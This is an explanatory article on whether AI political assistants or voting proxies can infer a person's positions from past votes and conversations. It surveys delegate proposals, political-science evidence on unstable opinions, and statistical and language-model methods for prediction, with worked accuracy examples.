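# Can an AI assistant infer a person's political positions from past behaviour without asking?

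## What is being claimed, and what would count as reliable?

An AI political assistant is a program that learns a person's political views and uses them to advise that person on how to vote or to vote on their behalf. Current proposals mostly assume a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The assistant could ask people for their views, but some writers think it could often infer them from how people have voted and what they have said. Researchers have partly tested whether such inferences are accurate enough to act on.

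Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders set out the idea in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy* published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in October 2025. They start from how little information passes between citizens and their representatives. Voters choose a candidate based on a few prominent issues, perhaps vote on a ballot measure, and leave the official to work out the rest. Schneier and Sanders imagine more frequent ballots with hundreds of items. Nobody has time to study that many, so an AI assistant, which they call a proxy, would do much of that work. If a person's voting history and past exchanges with the assistant clearly indicate a position on a new question, "the AI wouldn't even need to consult you." Otherwise, it would ask clarifying questions.

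That sentence comes in a passage about helping people decide how to vote. Schneier and Sanders treat a proxy that casts the vote as a separate and "far more speculative" step. As a further step, they sketch a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote, consulting their owners on the issues those owners care about most. They concede that a system that extrapolates from one answer to another may be wrong, and may fail to generalise from one type of ballot question to the next. They propose that the proxy guess, check the guess with its owner, and learn from the result how often it needs to ask. This is sensible, but every check uses some of the attention that the proxy was supposed to save.

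In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar proposal for a smaller setting, decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs (Rodrigues, 2026, *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*). DAOs are online groups whose members vote on spending and rules, usually with more votes for those who hold more of the group's tokens. They face thousands of decisions across many specialisms, but few members take part, and many of those who do take part delegate their votes to large token holders. Buterin would give each member a personal language model, trained on that member's past messages and stated values, to vote on the member's behalf.

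Buterin's rule for asking is narrower than the one Schneier and Sanders propose. The agent consults its owner only when it is unsure how the owner would vote and the issue matters. On a minor question it votes on its best guess, however weak. Buterin's design therefore allows some wrong votes so that the agent can ask its owner less often. How well this works depends largely on whether the agent can tell which issues its owner would consider minor.

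Agents of roughly this kind already exist. Event Horizon, an organisation that takes part in DAO votes, reported in *Event Horizon Updates* that users had created more than 120 individual voting agents in the first couple of weeks after launch. Users shape each agent through dialogue and can override any decision by voting manually. The number of agents created does not show how often they voted as their owners would have.

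The nearest thing the general public uses is an ordinary chatbot. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news summary of the same survey, 40% of that group wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That is about 3% of adults. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, but the poll sampled a different population and asked a broader question. Most people seem wary of using a chatbot to help decide their vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*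 (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents were not comfortable doing so for the midterms. They have some reason to be wary, since *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

The people in these surveys can tell the chatbot what they want. The proposals above are bolder because they would have the assistant infer what people want.

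### Four things an assistant might infer

"Inferring someone's politics" can mean at least four tasks. An assistant might infer which party a person supports, or their general ideology, meaning roughly how far to the left or right they stand. Political scientists often express ideology as an ideal point, a number or short list of numbers that places someone on the main lines of political disagreement. The assistant might also infer a position on a familiar issue, such as whether to admit more refugees, or a vote on a specific new measure, with a particular text, cost and set of sponsors. The tasks usually get harder in that order, but a new measure that divides people cleanly along party lines may be easier to predict than an old issue that few people have thought about.

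A voter interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) shows why knowing someone's party isn't enough to infer their positions. Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going over the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson usually votes for Republicans, but chooses a Democrat or a third party when the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and identifies as "left" on immigration. A system that correctly labelled Johnson a Republican would get some races right but others wrong, along with at least one major issue, and it couldn't use the label to tell which.

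Ideology is more detailed than party but has a similar weakness, since an ideal point reduces many opinions to one or a few numbers. Suppose one person wants open borders and very low taxes, while another has moderate views on both. They may have the same score on a single left-right scale. An assistant that knew only their scores would give them the same advice on an immigration measure, which would serve at least one of them badly.

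The proposals depend most on the step from a familiar issue to a new measure. Schneier and Sanders themselves point out that popular policy ideas can fail at the ballot when the wording is slightly off. If so, some people who favour an idea vote against the text, and an assistant can't predict their vote just from knowing that they favour the idea. Suppose a city asks its voters to approve an affordable housing bond that property taxes will repay. A resident who has argued for more housing in every conversation the assistant has stored may still vote no, because of the tax or because they distrust the agency that would spend the money. The resident has to choose between things they care about, and the stored conversations may not show how they rank them. In a class experiment with voting agents, described in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the organisers found that the agents had little understanding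 of how their humans might trade off issues.

Many prediction systems also use other people's answers, which may not exist yet for a new measure. If thousands of people have already answered a survey question, a program can find those who resemble the person whose answer it is predicting and copy their answer. A good score on old survey questions can therefore depend heavily on data that an assistant might not have before the first vote on a new measure.

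### The record, and how to score a prediction

An assistant's record of a person can take many forms, and some are better evidence of political positions than others. Schneier and Sanders mention votes and past interactions with the AI. Buterin's agents would learn from messages and explicit statements of values. Existing voting-advice websites ask a few questions and use the answers, and an assistant with a long-term memory may keep only a summary of what its user has told it. An earlier answer to a policy question is a position the person stated when asked directly, and it may bear closely on the next question. A vote for a candidate endorses a bundle of positions, some of which the voter may dislike. Even a long history of conversations with an assistant may contain very little about politics. NPR reported that Johnson, who uses ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting, recalled that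 the chatbot had declined to help when politics came up once before.

A preference model is a system that predicts a person's choices from such a record. Its usual measure is accuracy, the share of its predictions that turn out right. Accuracy means little without a baseline, which is the accuracy of a simple rule that uses little or no information about the person. If 70% of voters back a proposal, a program that predicts "yes" for everybody is right 70% of the time. A preference model that scores 72% on that proposal adds almost nothing useful, but the same score would be a real achievement on an evenly split question, where the baseline is 50%.

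Researchers often report macro F1 as well, because a program that always predicts the majority answer can have high accuracy but will have a low macro F1. For each answer, precision (*P*) is the share of people predicted to give that answer who actually gave it, and recall (*R*) is the share of people who gave that answer for whom the program predicted it. The F1 score for that answer is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores across answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The rule that always predicts yes has precision 0.70 and recall 1 for the yes answer, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 for the no answer is 0, because it never predicts no. The average is 0.41, below the 0.5 or so that a coin toss scores on an evenly split question.

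The measures can give conflicting results, as a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters shows. Of the 500 Democrats, 450 vote yes, and of the 500 Republicans, 250 do. That makes 700 yes votes and 300 no votes.

| Rule | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Yes voters predicted correctly | No voters predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict yes | 70% | 0.41 | 100% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 0.48 | 50% | 50% |
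| Yes for Democrats, no for Republicans | 70% | 0.69 | 64% | 83% |
| A hypothetical preference model | 78% | 0.71 | 90% | 50% |

The party rule assumes that the program has identified everyone's party correctly, yet its accuracy on the measure is the same as always predicting yes. Party does carry some information here, which is why macro F1 rises from 0.41 to 0.69. The preference model in the last row beats both rules on accuracy and macro F1, but for people who oppose the measure it is no better than a coin flip.

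Always predicting the majority view is a weak baseline for an assistant that claims to know the individual. A fairer test is whether the assistant beats a rule based on a few easily collected facts, most importantly party. Studies use different baselines, and a weak one can make a modest system look impressive.

### A good average and a reliable delegate

An AI delegate, an agent that votes or argues on behalf of one person, has to be right about that person. In the electorate above, the party rule is 70% accurate overall, but it gets the right vote nine times in ten for a Democrat and only half the time for a Republican. An assistant that recognised this difference could vote on behalf of Democrats and ask Republicans how they want to vote, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders have in mind. It would need to estimate reliably how likely each prediction is to be right, which is called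 calibration, and it would need a rule for when to ask about a weak prediction.

A program can predict the total correctly while misjudging many individual voters. Suppose 700 people would vote yes and 300 would vote no, and the program misreads 100 people on each side. It still forecasts the correct result, 700 to 300, but it would cast the wrong vote for 200 people, including a third of the losing side. Reproducing the results of a survey or an election with simulated voters is therefore weak evidence that a delegate would represent any one voter correctly.

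Averages over many questions have the same problem. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the assistant gets about 24 of 30 ballot items right for every user, or that it gets all 30 right for four users in five and none for the fifth. Real systems will fall somewhere between, and the average doesn't show where. If the errors are concentrated among people whose views are unusual for their party or neighbourhood, the assistant fails the voters who would have gained the most from a personal delegate over a party label.

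No system should have to reach 100% accuracy, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again later. How often they repeat their answer, known as retest agreement, affects how accurate any prediction can be. How much further error is tolerable depends partly on what the assistant does with its prediction. A person can still reject a mistaken recommendation, but a mistaken vote counts unless somebody catches it. Schneier and Sanders expect people to differ in their tolerance for mistakes and would let each owner set how often the proxy checks in. *Event Horizon Updates* describes a manual override for every decision, but an owner has to notice a vote to override it, and Buterin's case for delegates starts from the fact that most people don't have time to follow every vote.

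## Do people hold settled positions for an assistant to find?

An assistant that infers a person's position assumes that the person has one. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how often that is true. Some people may have no view on a question, or a view that depends on what they were last thinking about. Others have a firm view that has little to do with the rest of their politics, so an assistant could know a great deal about them and still guess wrong.

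### Why answers change

The modern argument began with the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he used interviews with the same American voters over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by coin toss.

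Converse also studied constraint, his term for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Constraint was much weaker among ordinary voters than among political elites. A legislator known for cutting taxes would probably oppose expanding welfare services too, but voters who favoured more welfare services tended to be the most insistent on lower taxes. Converse rejected the explanation that these voters had personal combinations of views that made sense to them, because such combinations should stay the same from one interview to the next, and the answers didn't.

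Answers from the first and second interviews predicted people's answers in the third about equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse instead proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electrical power, on which Converse put the share of people with real opinions below 20%. It fitted other questions less well. If the model is right, an assistant can't use any record to predict the random answers, and asking the person only produces another random answer.

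Converse found that people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on it. A user's comments on a topic they bring up unprompted are therefore probably better evidence of their position than comments on a topic the assistant introduced.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) suggested a less bleak explanation, that most people hold reasons for both sides of most issues. When asked a question, they average whichever reasons come to mind, which tend to be those they have thought about recently. One teacher, interviewed in May 1987, emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. An assistant that had stored only the May conversation would have confidently predicted the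 wrong answer in June.

The teacher was not unusual, since about three-quarters of people expressed some conflict on each of three issues when interviewers encouraged them to stop and think before answering. Zaller and Feldman also describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of respondents would allow communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. On this account, people may still lean one way over many occasions, and an assistant could learn which way. But a few conversations may give a poor sample of someone's reasons, and the wording of a ballot measure may bring different reasons to mind.

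Other researchers blamed the survey questions for unstable answers. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated that vague questions and answer categories explained nearly all the inconsistency. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged answers to many questions on the same broad issue, such as government involvement in the economy, and found the averages much more stable than single answers. With enough questions, their stability could approach that of party identification, which Converse had found to be far steadier than any policy opinion. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, likewise argued that researchers had overstated how unstable and incoherent public opinion is.

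Stable average scores are good evidence that many people have a stable general outlook, but they don't settle the dispute. Someone who answered 40 questions by tossing a coin would also get a stable score, near the middle each time. And a stable average doesn't make a single answer less noisy, yet an assistant has to predict a single answer when its user faces one ballot measure.

The newest evidence challenges both explanations. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated yes/no or two-way questions within the same survey, a few questions apart. Most were choices between two hypothetical candidates described by lists of attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. They had almost no time to change their minds, and hardly any seem to have noticed the repetition. Improving the wording of four established survey questions made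 no clear difference.

Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decision-making. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices. The best strategy was to choose A every time. Across eight similar experiments, about half of the participants did not consistently follow a fixed rule. The task is artificial, and people may treat it as a puzzle about odds rather than a political choice. Still, it shows that people sometimes know which option is better for them and choose the other.

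Instability also depended on the question and the effort people made. Hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. People who spent about two seconds on a choice between candidates chose no more consistently than chance. Instability fell to about 22% among those who spent ten seconds and then levelled off. Ballot measures can be long and unfamiliar, so a voter who skims one may be harder to predict than the average figure suggests.

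### Defending answers they never gave

Schneier and Sanders would have a proxy check its guesses with its owner, but experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people may approve a wrong guess. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper survey of moral and political opinions. They then used a trick with the paper to reverse two of the statements each person had rated, so that the person appeared to have taken the opposite position. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two changes. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

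Hall and a larger team repeated the trick during Sweden's 2010 general election and reported the results in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions so that each person's overall score matched the opposing coalition. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered overall score as their own.

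These participants believed they were reading their own answers, in their own handwriting. People might be readier to reject a claim that an assistant clearly labelled as a guess. But an assistant that says "you have previously supported this" puts people in a position much like that of the participants, and they could repeatedly approve a false summary in its memory. Their approval would then make the assistant more confident in its mistake. Asking for the person's view before showing them the guess would avoid this, although it takes more of their time.

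### How much of an opinion is predictable?

The arguments about stability and constraint don't establish how much of each there is. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates both. It uses a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, who asked Americans the same 13 policy questions in January and February 2014, with 1,137 respondents in the first round and 513 in the second. The questions covered prominent issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration, and the possible answers were specific policies.

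For each question, Lauderdale and colleagues modelled a person's answer as the sum of three parts:

*answer* = *bθ* + *v* + *u*

Here *θ* is the person's ideal point on a single left-right dimension, and *b* is how strongly that dimension affects answers to the question. *v* is the person's stable departure from what their ideology predicts, and *u* is whatever changes between the two interviews. The model treats *bθ*, *v* and *u* as independent, so their variances add up to the total variance in people's answers. The share due to ideology, for example, is the variance of *bθ* divided by that total.

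On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, stable personal views for 42% and instability for 45% (figures are rounded). Most of what was stable about people's opinions was therefore unrelated to their position on a single left-right scale. This contradicts Converse's claim that there were few stable personal combinations of opinions, at least for prominent issues over six weeks. In *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a later book using repeated interviews in Britain, the same three researchers found that stable personal views were widespread and affected people's political choices.

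The shares describe variation on an underlying scale, not accuracy. If the model's assumptions hold, they can be converted into rough accuracies for a yes/no question that splits people evenly. Predicting from a component that makes up a share *s* of the variation gives an accuracy of 1/2 + arcsin(√*s*)/π. An earlier answer to the same question predicts less well than the settled view behind it, because the earlier answer also contains noise.

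| What the predictor knows about the person | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Exact ideal point on one dimension | 62% |
| Exact ideal point on two dimensions | 66% |
| One earlier answer to the same question | 69% |
| Settled view on the question | 77% |

One earlier answer to the same question thus predicts a person's answer better than perfect knowledge of their ideology, but an assistant won't have an earlier answer to a new ballot measure. It would have to ask, or find evidence of the stable personal view elsewhere, such as in a conversation about the same subject. A more flexible model may be able to predict some of that view from the person's other answers. When Lauderdale and colleagues added a second ideological dimension, the share due to ideology rose from 14% to 24%, and the share due to instability did not change. The record can't be used to predict the unstable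 part unless it also shows what affects the person's answer on the day.

The accuracies in the table may be slightly lower than they would be for a yes/no vote. When Lauderdale and colleagues combined the seven possible answers into three, the ideological share rose to 20% and instability fell. People were more consistent about which direction they wanted policy to move than about how far. But all 13 issues were prominent, and the researchers expected more instability on obscure ones.

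Results varied widely around the averages, both between issues and between people. Ideology mattered most on Medicare, personal views mattered most on immigration, and positions on unions were the least stable. Among people with above-average political knowledge, ideology explained 23% of the variation and instability 38%, compared with 12% and 51% among the rest. Among state legislators, ideology explained 55%. Methods that work well on politicians may therefore work much less well on voters.

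Local questions may be especially hard to predict from ideology. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) studied a survey of Baltimore residents about matters such as neighbourhood businesses and travel. Conservatives' and liberals' answers differed by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the questions were not about policy, but city ballots often concern the same parts of life. Zaller came to think that his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, had neglected opinions that ideology does not explain. One example he gave was hatred of taxes, which could easily decide how someone votes on a housing bond.

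Language models tend to portray people as more ideologically consistent than they are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographic details, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the models answer as those people. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong in the models' answers as in the respondents' own. GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated these correlations more than the smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. None of the models were given the respondents' past answers, which might have corrected some of the stereotyping.

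### People who only look moderate

An average of someone's positions can be particularly misleading if it falls near the political centre. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argued that ideology scores measure how consistently someone takes liberal or conservative positions, not how moderate those positions are. An article on the political science website Good Authority, *The real extremists are American voters, not politicians*, describes a survey that offered seven answers on each issue, including extreme ones such as setting a maximum income or banning the sale of birth control pills. Someone who favoured both policies could have a centrist average.

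Researchers disagree about how many people are like this. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) analysed policy surveys of more than 280,000 Americans from 2012 to 2018. It sorted people into those whose answers fit a left-right scale, those with genuine views that don't fit it, and those who seemed to answer at random. Most people fit the scale, including many in the middle. A real centrist might oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 and cutting it to $5. One answer looks conservative and the other liberal, but both are easy to predict once the proposals are known.

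Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, objected that the method was bound to find too many such people. It allowed those on the left-right scale to sit anywhere along a line, but required everyone with unusual views to share one set of answer probabilities. For example, one group might be liberal on economic issues and conservative on social ones, and another the reverse. Neither fits a left-right scale, but the model's category for unusual views can fit only one of them, so the model tends to place the other on the line, often near the middle. In simulations where people's views were known, the model misclassified many of them in this way.

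This objection is strong enough that we shouldn't treat the original figure of roughly three-quarters of voters on the scale as the share whose positions an assistant could infer from their ideology. Fowler and colleagues themselves accept that a person's previous answer to a question predicts the next one better than their average ideology does. They also needed at least 20 policy answers from each person to sort people reliably. An assistant with only a few remarks may be unable to tell a centrist from someone with strong but mixed views.

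### The accuracy ceiling

If people's own answers vary, even a predictor that knew everyone's settled view would sometimes be marked wrong. Retest agreement can be used to estimate how often. Suppose that everyone has a settled view on a yes/no question, and that each answer departs from it with probability *e*, which is less than one half. Two answers agree if both match the settled view or both depart from it, since there is only one other answer to give. Retest agreement is therefore

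*r* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

Multiplying out gives 2*r* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*)². Taking the square root and rearranging gives the accuracy ceiling:

1 − *e* = (1 + √(2*r* − 1))/2

If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, *e* is about 0.11 and the ceiling is about 89%. The ceiling is higher than retest agreement because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a perfect prediction is compared with only one. Jenke and King use an equivalent formula for instability, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a person's probability of choosing one of the two options.

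The calculation assumes that everyone has the same error rate, which is probably false. In Converse's black and white model, some people never change their answer and the rest choose between two answers at random. Retest agreement of 80% would then mean that 60% of people had fixed views and that half of the other 40% repeated their answer by chance. A perfect predictor would be right about the 60% and about half of the rest, so its maximum accuracy would be only 80%. For other mixtures of more and less consistent people, the maximum falls between these two cases.

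| Retest agreement | Ceiling if everyone has the same error rate | Ceiling if people have fixed views or toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, as on Converse's typical question | 77% | 65% |
| 77%, the average in Jenke and King's surveys | 87% | 77% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Both versions also assume that a person's departures from their settled view are independent across occasions, that the view itself doesn't change between the two answers, and that nobody repeats an answer from memory. Real changes of mind lower retest agreement and make the ceiling look too low. This is a serious problem for Converse's figure, which compares answers given about two years apart. Memory has the opposite effect. An assistant could also beat the ceiling if it knew what was on the person's mind that day, because it could then predict some of the departures. The formula does not apply to questions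 with more than two possible answers.

Some studies of digital twins, language models that answer as a particular real person would, divide accuracy by retest agreement and report the result as a normalised score. A perfect predictor can score above 1. With retest agreement of 80% and equal error rates, for example, it would be right about 89% of the time and score 0.89/0.80, or about 1.11. A twin with a score of 1 would be right 80% of the time, and could still improve by nine percentage points.

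## How does an assistant turn a record into a prediction?

An assistant has to use what it knows about a person to predict how they would answer a question they haven't answered. Statistical models do this with explicit probabilities, while language models do it in ways that are harder to inspect. A small invented example shows the limits they share.

### Three past votes and a new measure

Suppose a city has two types of voter, A and B, in equal numbers. Type A voters tend to approve public spending, and type B voters tend to reject it. On each of three past spending measures, 80% of type A voters and 30% of type B voters voted yes. An assistant knows only that its user voted yes on all three.

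If the three votes are independent once we know a voter's type, a type A voter had a 0.8³ = 0.512 chance of voting yes every time, and a type B voter had a 0.3³ = 0.027 chance. The types are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives

P(A | three yes votes) = 0.512/(0.512 + 0.027) ≈ 0.95

The city now votes on a housing bond, which 75% of type A voters and 25% of type B voters support. The user's chance of voting yes is an average over the two types:

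P(yes) = 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725

The assistant assigns a 95% probability to its user being type A, but if it voted yes on the bond for the user, it would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Adding more past votes of the same kind to the record would hardly help, because even a voter who is certainly type A has a one in four chance of opposing the bond.

| Past yes votes | Chance that the user is type A | Predicted chance of yes on the bond |
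|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 74.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 75.0% |

To get past 75%, the assistant would need to know what separates the type A voters who support the bond from those who don't, such as whether they own a home and would pay the tax. The calculation may also overstate the evidence. If all three past measures were library levies, the second and third votes would add little information to the first, and treating them as independent would count mostly the same evidence three times.

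The example assumes the assistant knows how each type votes on each measure. Real methods differ mainly in where they get that information.

### The ideal-point model

Political scientists usually replace the two types with a continuous scale. In the version that Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, developed for legislatures, the probability that a person votes yes on a measure is

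P(yes) = Φ(*β*·*x* − *α*)

Here *x* is the person's ideal point. The size of *β* shows how sharply the measure divides people along the scale, and its sign shows which end favours the measure. A higher *α* makes everyone less likely to vote yes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. If the scale has several dimensions, *x* and *β* each have one number per dimension, and *β*·*x* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

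The formula comes from a simple account of choice. Suppose a yes vote would put policy at position *ζ* and a no vote would leave it at *ψ*. People dislike each outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from their ideal point *x*, plus a random error, and vote for the one they dislike less. When we subtract the squared distance to *ζ* from the squared distance to *ψ*, the *x*² terms cancel and leave 2(*ζ* − *ψ*)*x* − (*ζ*² − *ψ*²). Dividing by *σ*, which measures the size of the random error, gives *β* = 2(*ζ* − *ψ*)/*σ* and *α* = (*ζ*² − *ψ*²)/*σ*. Someone whose ideal point is halfway between the two outcomes is equally likely to vote yes or no.

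In this form, the invented city's type A voters sit at *x* = 1 and its type B voters at *x* = −1. Each past measure then has *β* ≈ 0.68 and *α* ≈ −0.16, and the bond has *β* ≈ 0.67 and *α* = 0. Suppose voters can instead sit anywhere on the scale, following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To estimate the user's position, a program calculates how probable the three yes votes would be at each point and weights the result by how common that point is. The user's estimated ideal point moves from 0 to about 0.87, but the standard deviation falls only from 1 to about 0.79. The predicted chance of a yes vote on the bond is about 70%, close to the earlier answer. If an assistant stored 0.87 without its uncertainty, the estimate would look much more precise than it is. Some methods, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma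 identity* (2026), estimate a standard error along with each position.

Nobody knows *α* and *β* beforehand, so the program estimates them together with the ideal points from everybody's votes. The votes don't determine which end of the scale is which, since reversing the sign of every *x* and every *β* leaves the predictions unchanged. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing the positions of two legislators, such as Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at +1.

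The model therefore needs votes from many people on the same measures. Clinton and colleagues, for example, used about 444,000 individual votes from a single two-year session of the US House of Representatives. A new ballot measure has no votes yet, so its *α* and *β* have to come from another source, such as polls or the wording of the measure. Other kinds of records can also be used. For example, *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) estimates lawmakers' positions from political texts.

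A one-dimensional model places each person on a single line and discards everything about them that doesn't fit on it. In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, Gerrish and Blei (2012) fitted such a model to the House votes of 2009 and 2010. It matched 98% of the votes it had been fitted to, but only 80% of those cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed US involvement in foreign military engagements. Paul's votes followed a clear pattern within each policy area, but the model couldn't represent that pattern, so it placed him nearer the middle.

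To fix this, they added a personal correction to *x* for each issue and used a bill's text to work out which corrections apply. On a bill praising the volunteer programme AmeriCorps, the standard model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the adjusted model got one wrong. An assistant could adjust for issues in the same way, but only if the record contained enough votes on each issue to estimate the corrections. Ordinary voters cast far fewer votes than the hundreds that legislators cast each year.

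### Filling in a table of answers

Matrix factorisation, a method familiar from film recommendations, starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. Most cells may be empty. The program gives every person and every question a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicts a cell by multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up. In matrix notation,

*R* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

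where *R* is the table, *U* holds the people's factors and *V* holds the questions' factors. The program chooses the factors that best reproduce the filled cells, with a penalty on large values so that it doesn't simply memorise noise. It can then calculate a prediction for each empty cell.

Two factors are enough for the invented city. A yes counts as 1 and a no as −1. Each past measure has the factors (0.1, 0.5), where the first is its general popularity and the second is how strongly it divides the camps. The bond has (0, 0.5). Type A voters have the factors (1, 1) and type B voters have (1, −1). The predicted answer to a past measure is then 0.6 for type A, which is the average when 80% say yes, and −0.4 for type B. The user is 95% likely to be type A, so their second factor averages 0.9. Their predicted answer on the bond is therefore 0.45, which is again a 72.5% chance of yes.

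A program can find such factors without anyone labelling the camps. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) gave each person four factors in a 2016 survey of 64,600 American adults. The strongest factor was partisanship, and the second seemed to reflect how much support a policy had across parties. The third linked support for greener policies with opposition to abortion and gay marriage, a combination that a left-right scale would miss. A newcomer starts with the population's average factors, and the program updates them after each answer. The same calculation can help choose the next question.

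Matrix factorisation can recover only patterns that many people share. For some questions in that survey, predictions based on a person's answers to all the others had an average error close to 1 on the scale from −1 to 1, no better than guessing at random on a yes/no question. Doubling the number of factors from four to eight didn't reduce the overall error. The method may miss much of what Lauderdale and colleagues classed as stable personal opinion, because it can't recover a view that is unrelated to a person's other answers.

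A new measure is harder to predict, because no one's answer to it has been recorded. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tried to get around this by using the wording of the question. They used Alpaca-7B, an early, small language model, to turn each question into a list of numbers, and combined these with factors learned for each person and each survey year. Their data were answers to the US General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, converted to yes/no form.

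Kim and Lee scored their predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen positive answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When individual answers were missing at random, their method, which uses a language model, scored 0.868 and ordinary matrix factorisation scored 0.856. The language model added almost nothing because other people had answered the same questions. When Kim and Lee removed a question from the training data altogether, their method's score fell to 0.701, so the question's wording still helped but was much less useful than other people's answers.

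### Putting the record into a language model

The simplest way to personalise a language model is to put the record in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. In the example, the prompt would describe the three past measures and the user's votes on them, and include the text of the bond. This method needs no table of other people's answers, so it works for a measure that nobody has voted on. It also keeps details that the statistical models omit, such as a remark that the user distrusts the housing agency. If the record is too long, the assistant has to retrieve only the passages that seem relevant.

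The weakness is that the prompt contains no figures for how types A and B vote. The model has to rely on what it learned in training, and its answer may not be near 72.5%. Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o, a much more capable model than Alpaca-7B but now superseded, each person's demographic details and ten earlier answers. It predicted about 70% of answers correctly, compared with 67% for their own method on questions missing from its training data. But the ten answers were those most strongly correlated with the target answer, and finding them requires other people's answers to the same question. An assistant facing a new measure would have to guess which parts of the record were relevant.

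Prompted models can also respond to details that have nothing to do with the person. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) asked Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models to choose between pairs of policy proposals as particular adults in Chile, France and Brazil would. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices. On a common set of 3,982 Chilean choices, the models agreed with the real person 53% to 61% of the time, while picking whichever proposal was more popular among the participants was right 68% of the time. The prompts contained background details, and in some runs the person's own left-right placement, but no past choices, so the results show a weakness of prompting but don't fairly test an assistant with a full record.

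An assistant with long-term memory may instead store a summary and include it in later prompts. This saves space, but it can remove the uncertainty along with the detail. Suppose that after the three yes votes the assistant stores the note "type A voter" and deletes the votes. The user then votes no on three more measures of the same kind. With the full record, the chance that the user is type A would fall to 31%, and the predicted chance of a yes vote on the bond would fall to 40%. An assistant that treated its note as a fact would still predict a 75% chance of a yes vote.

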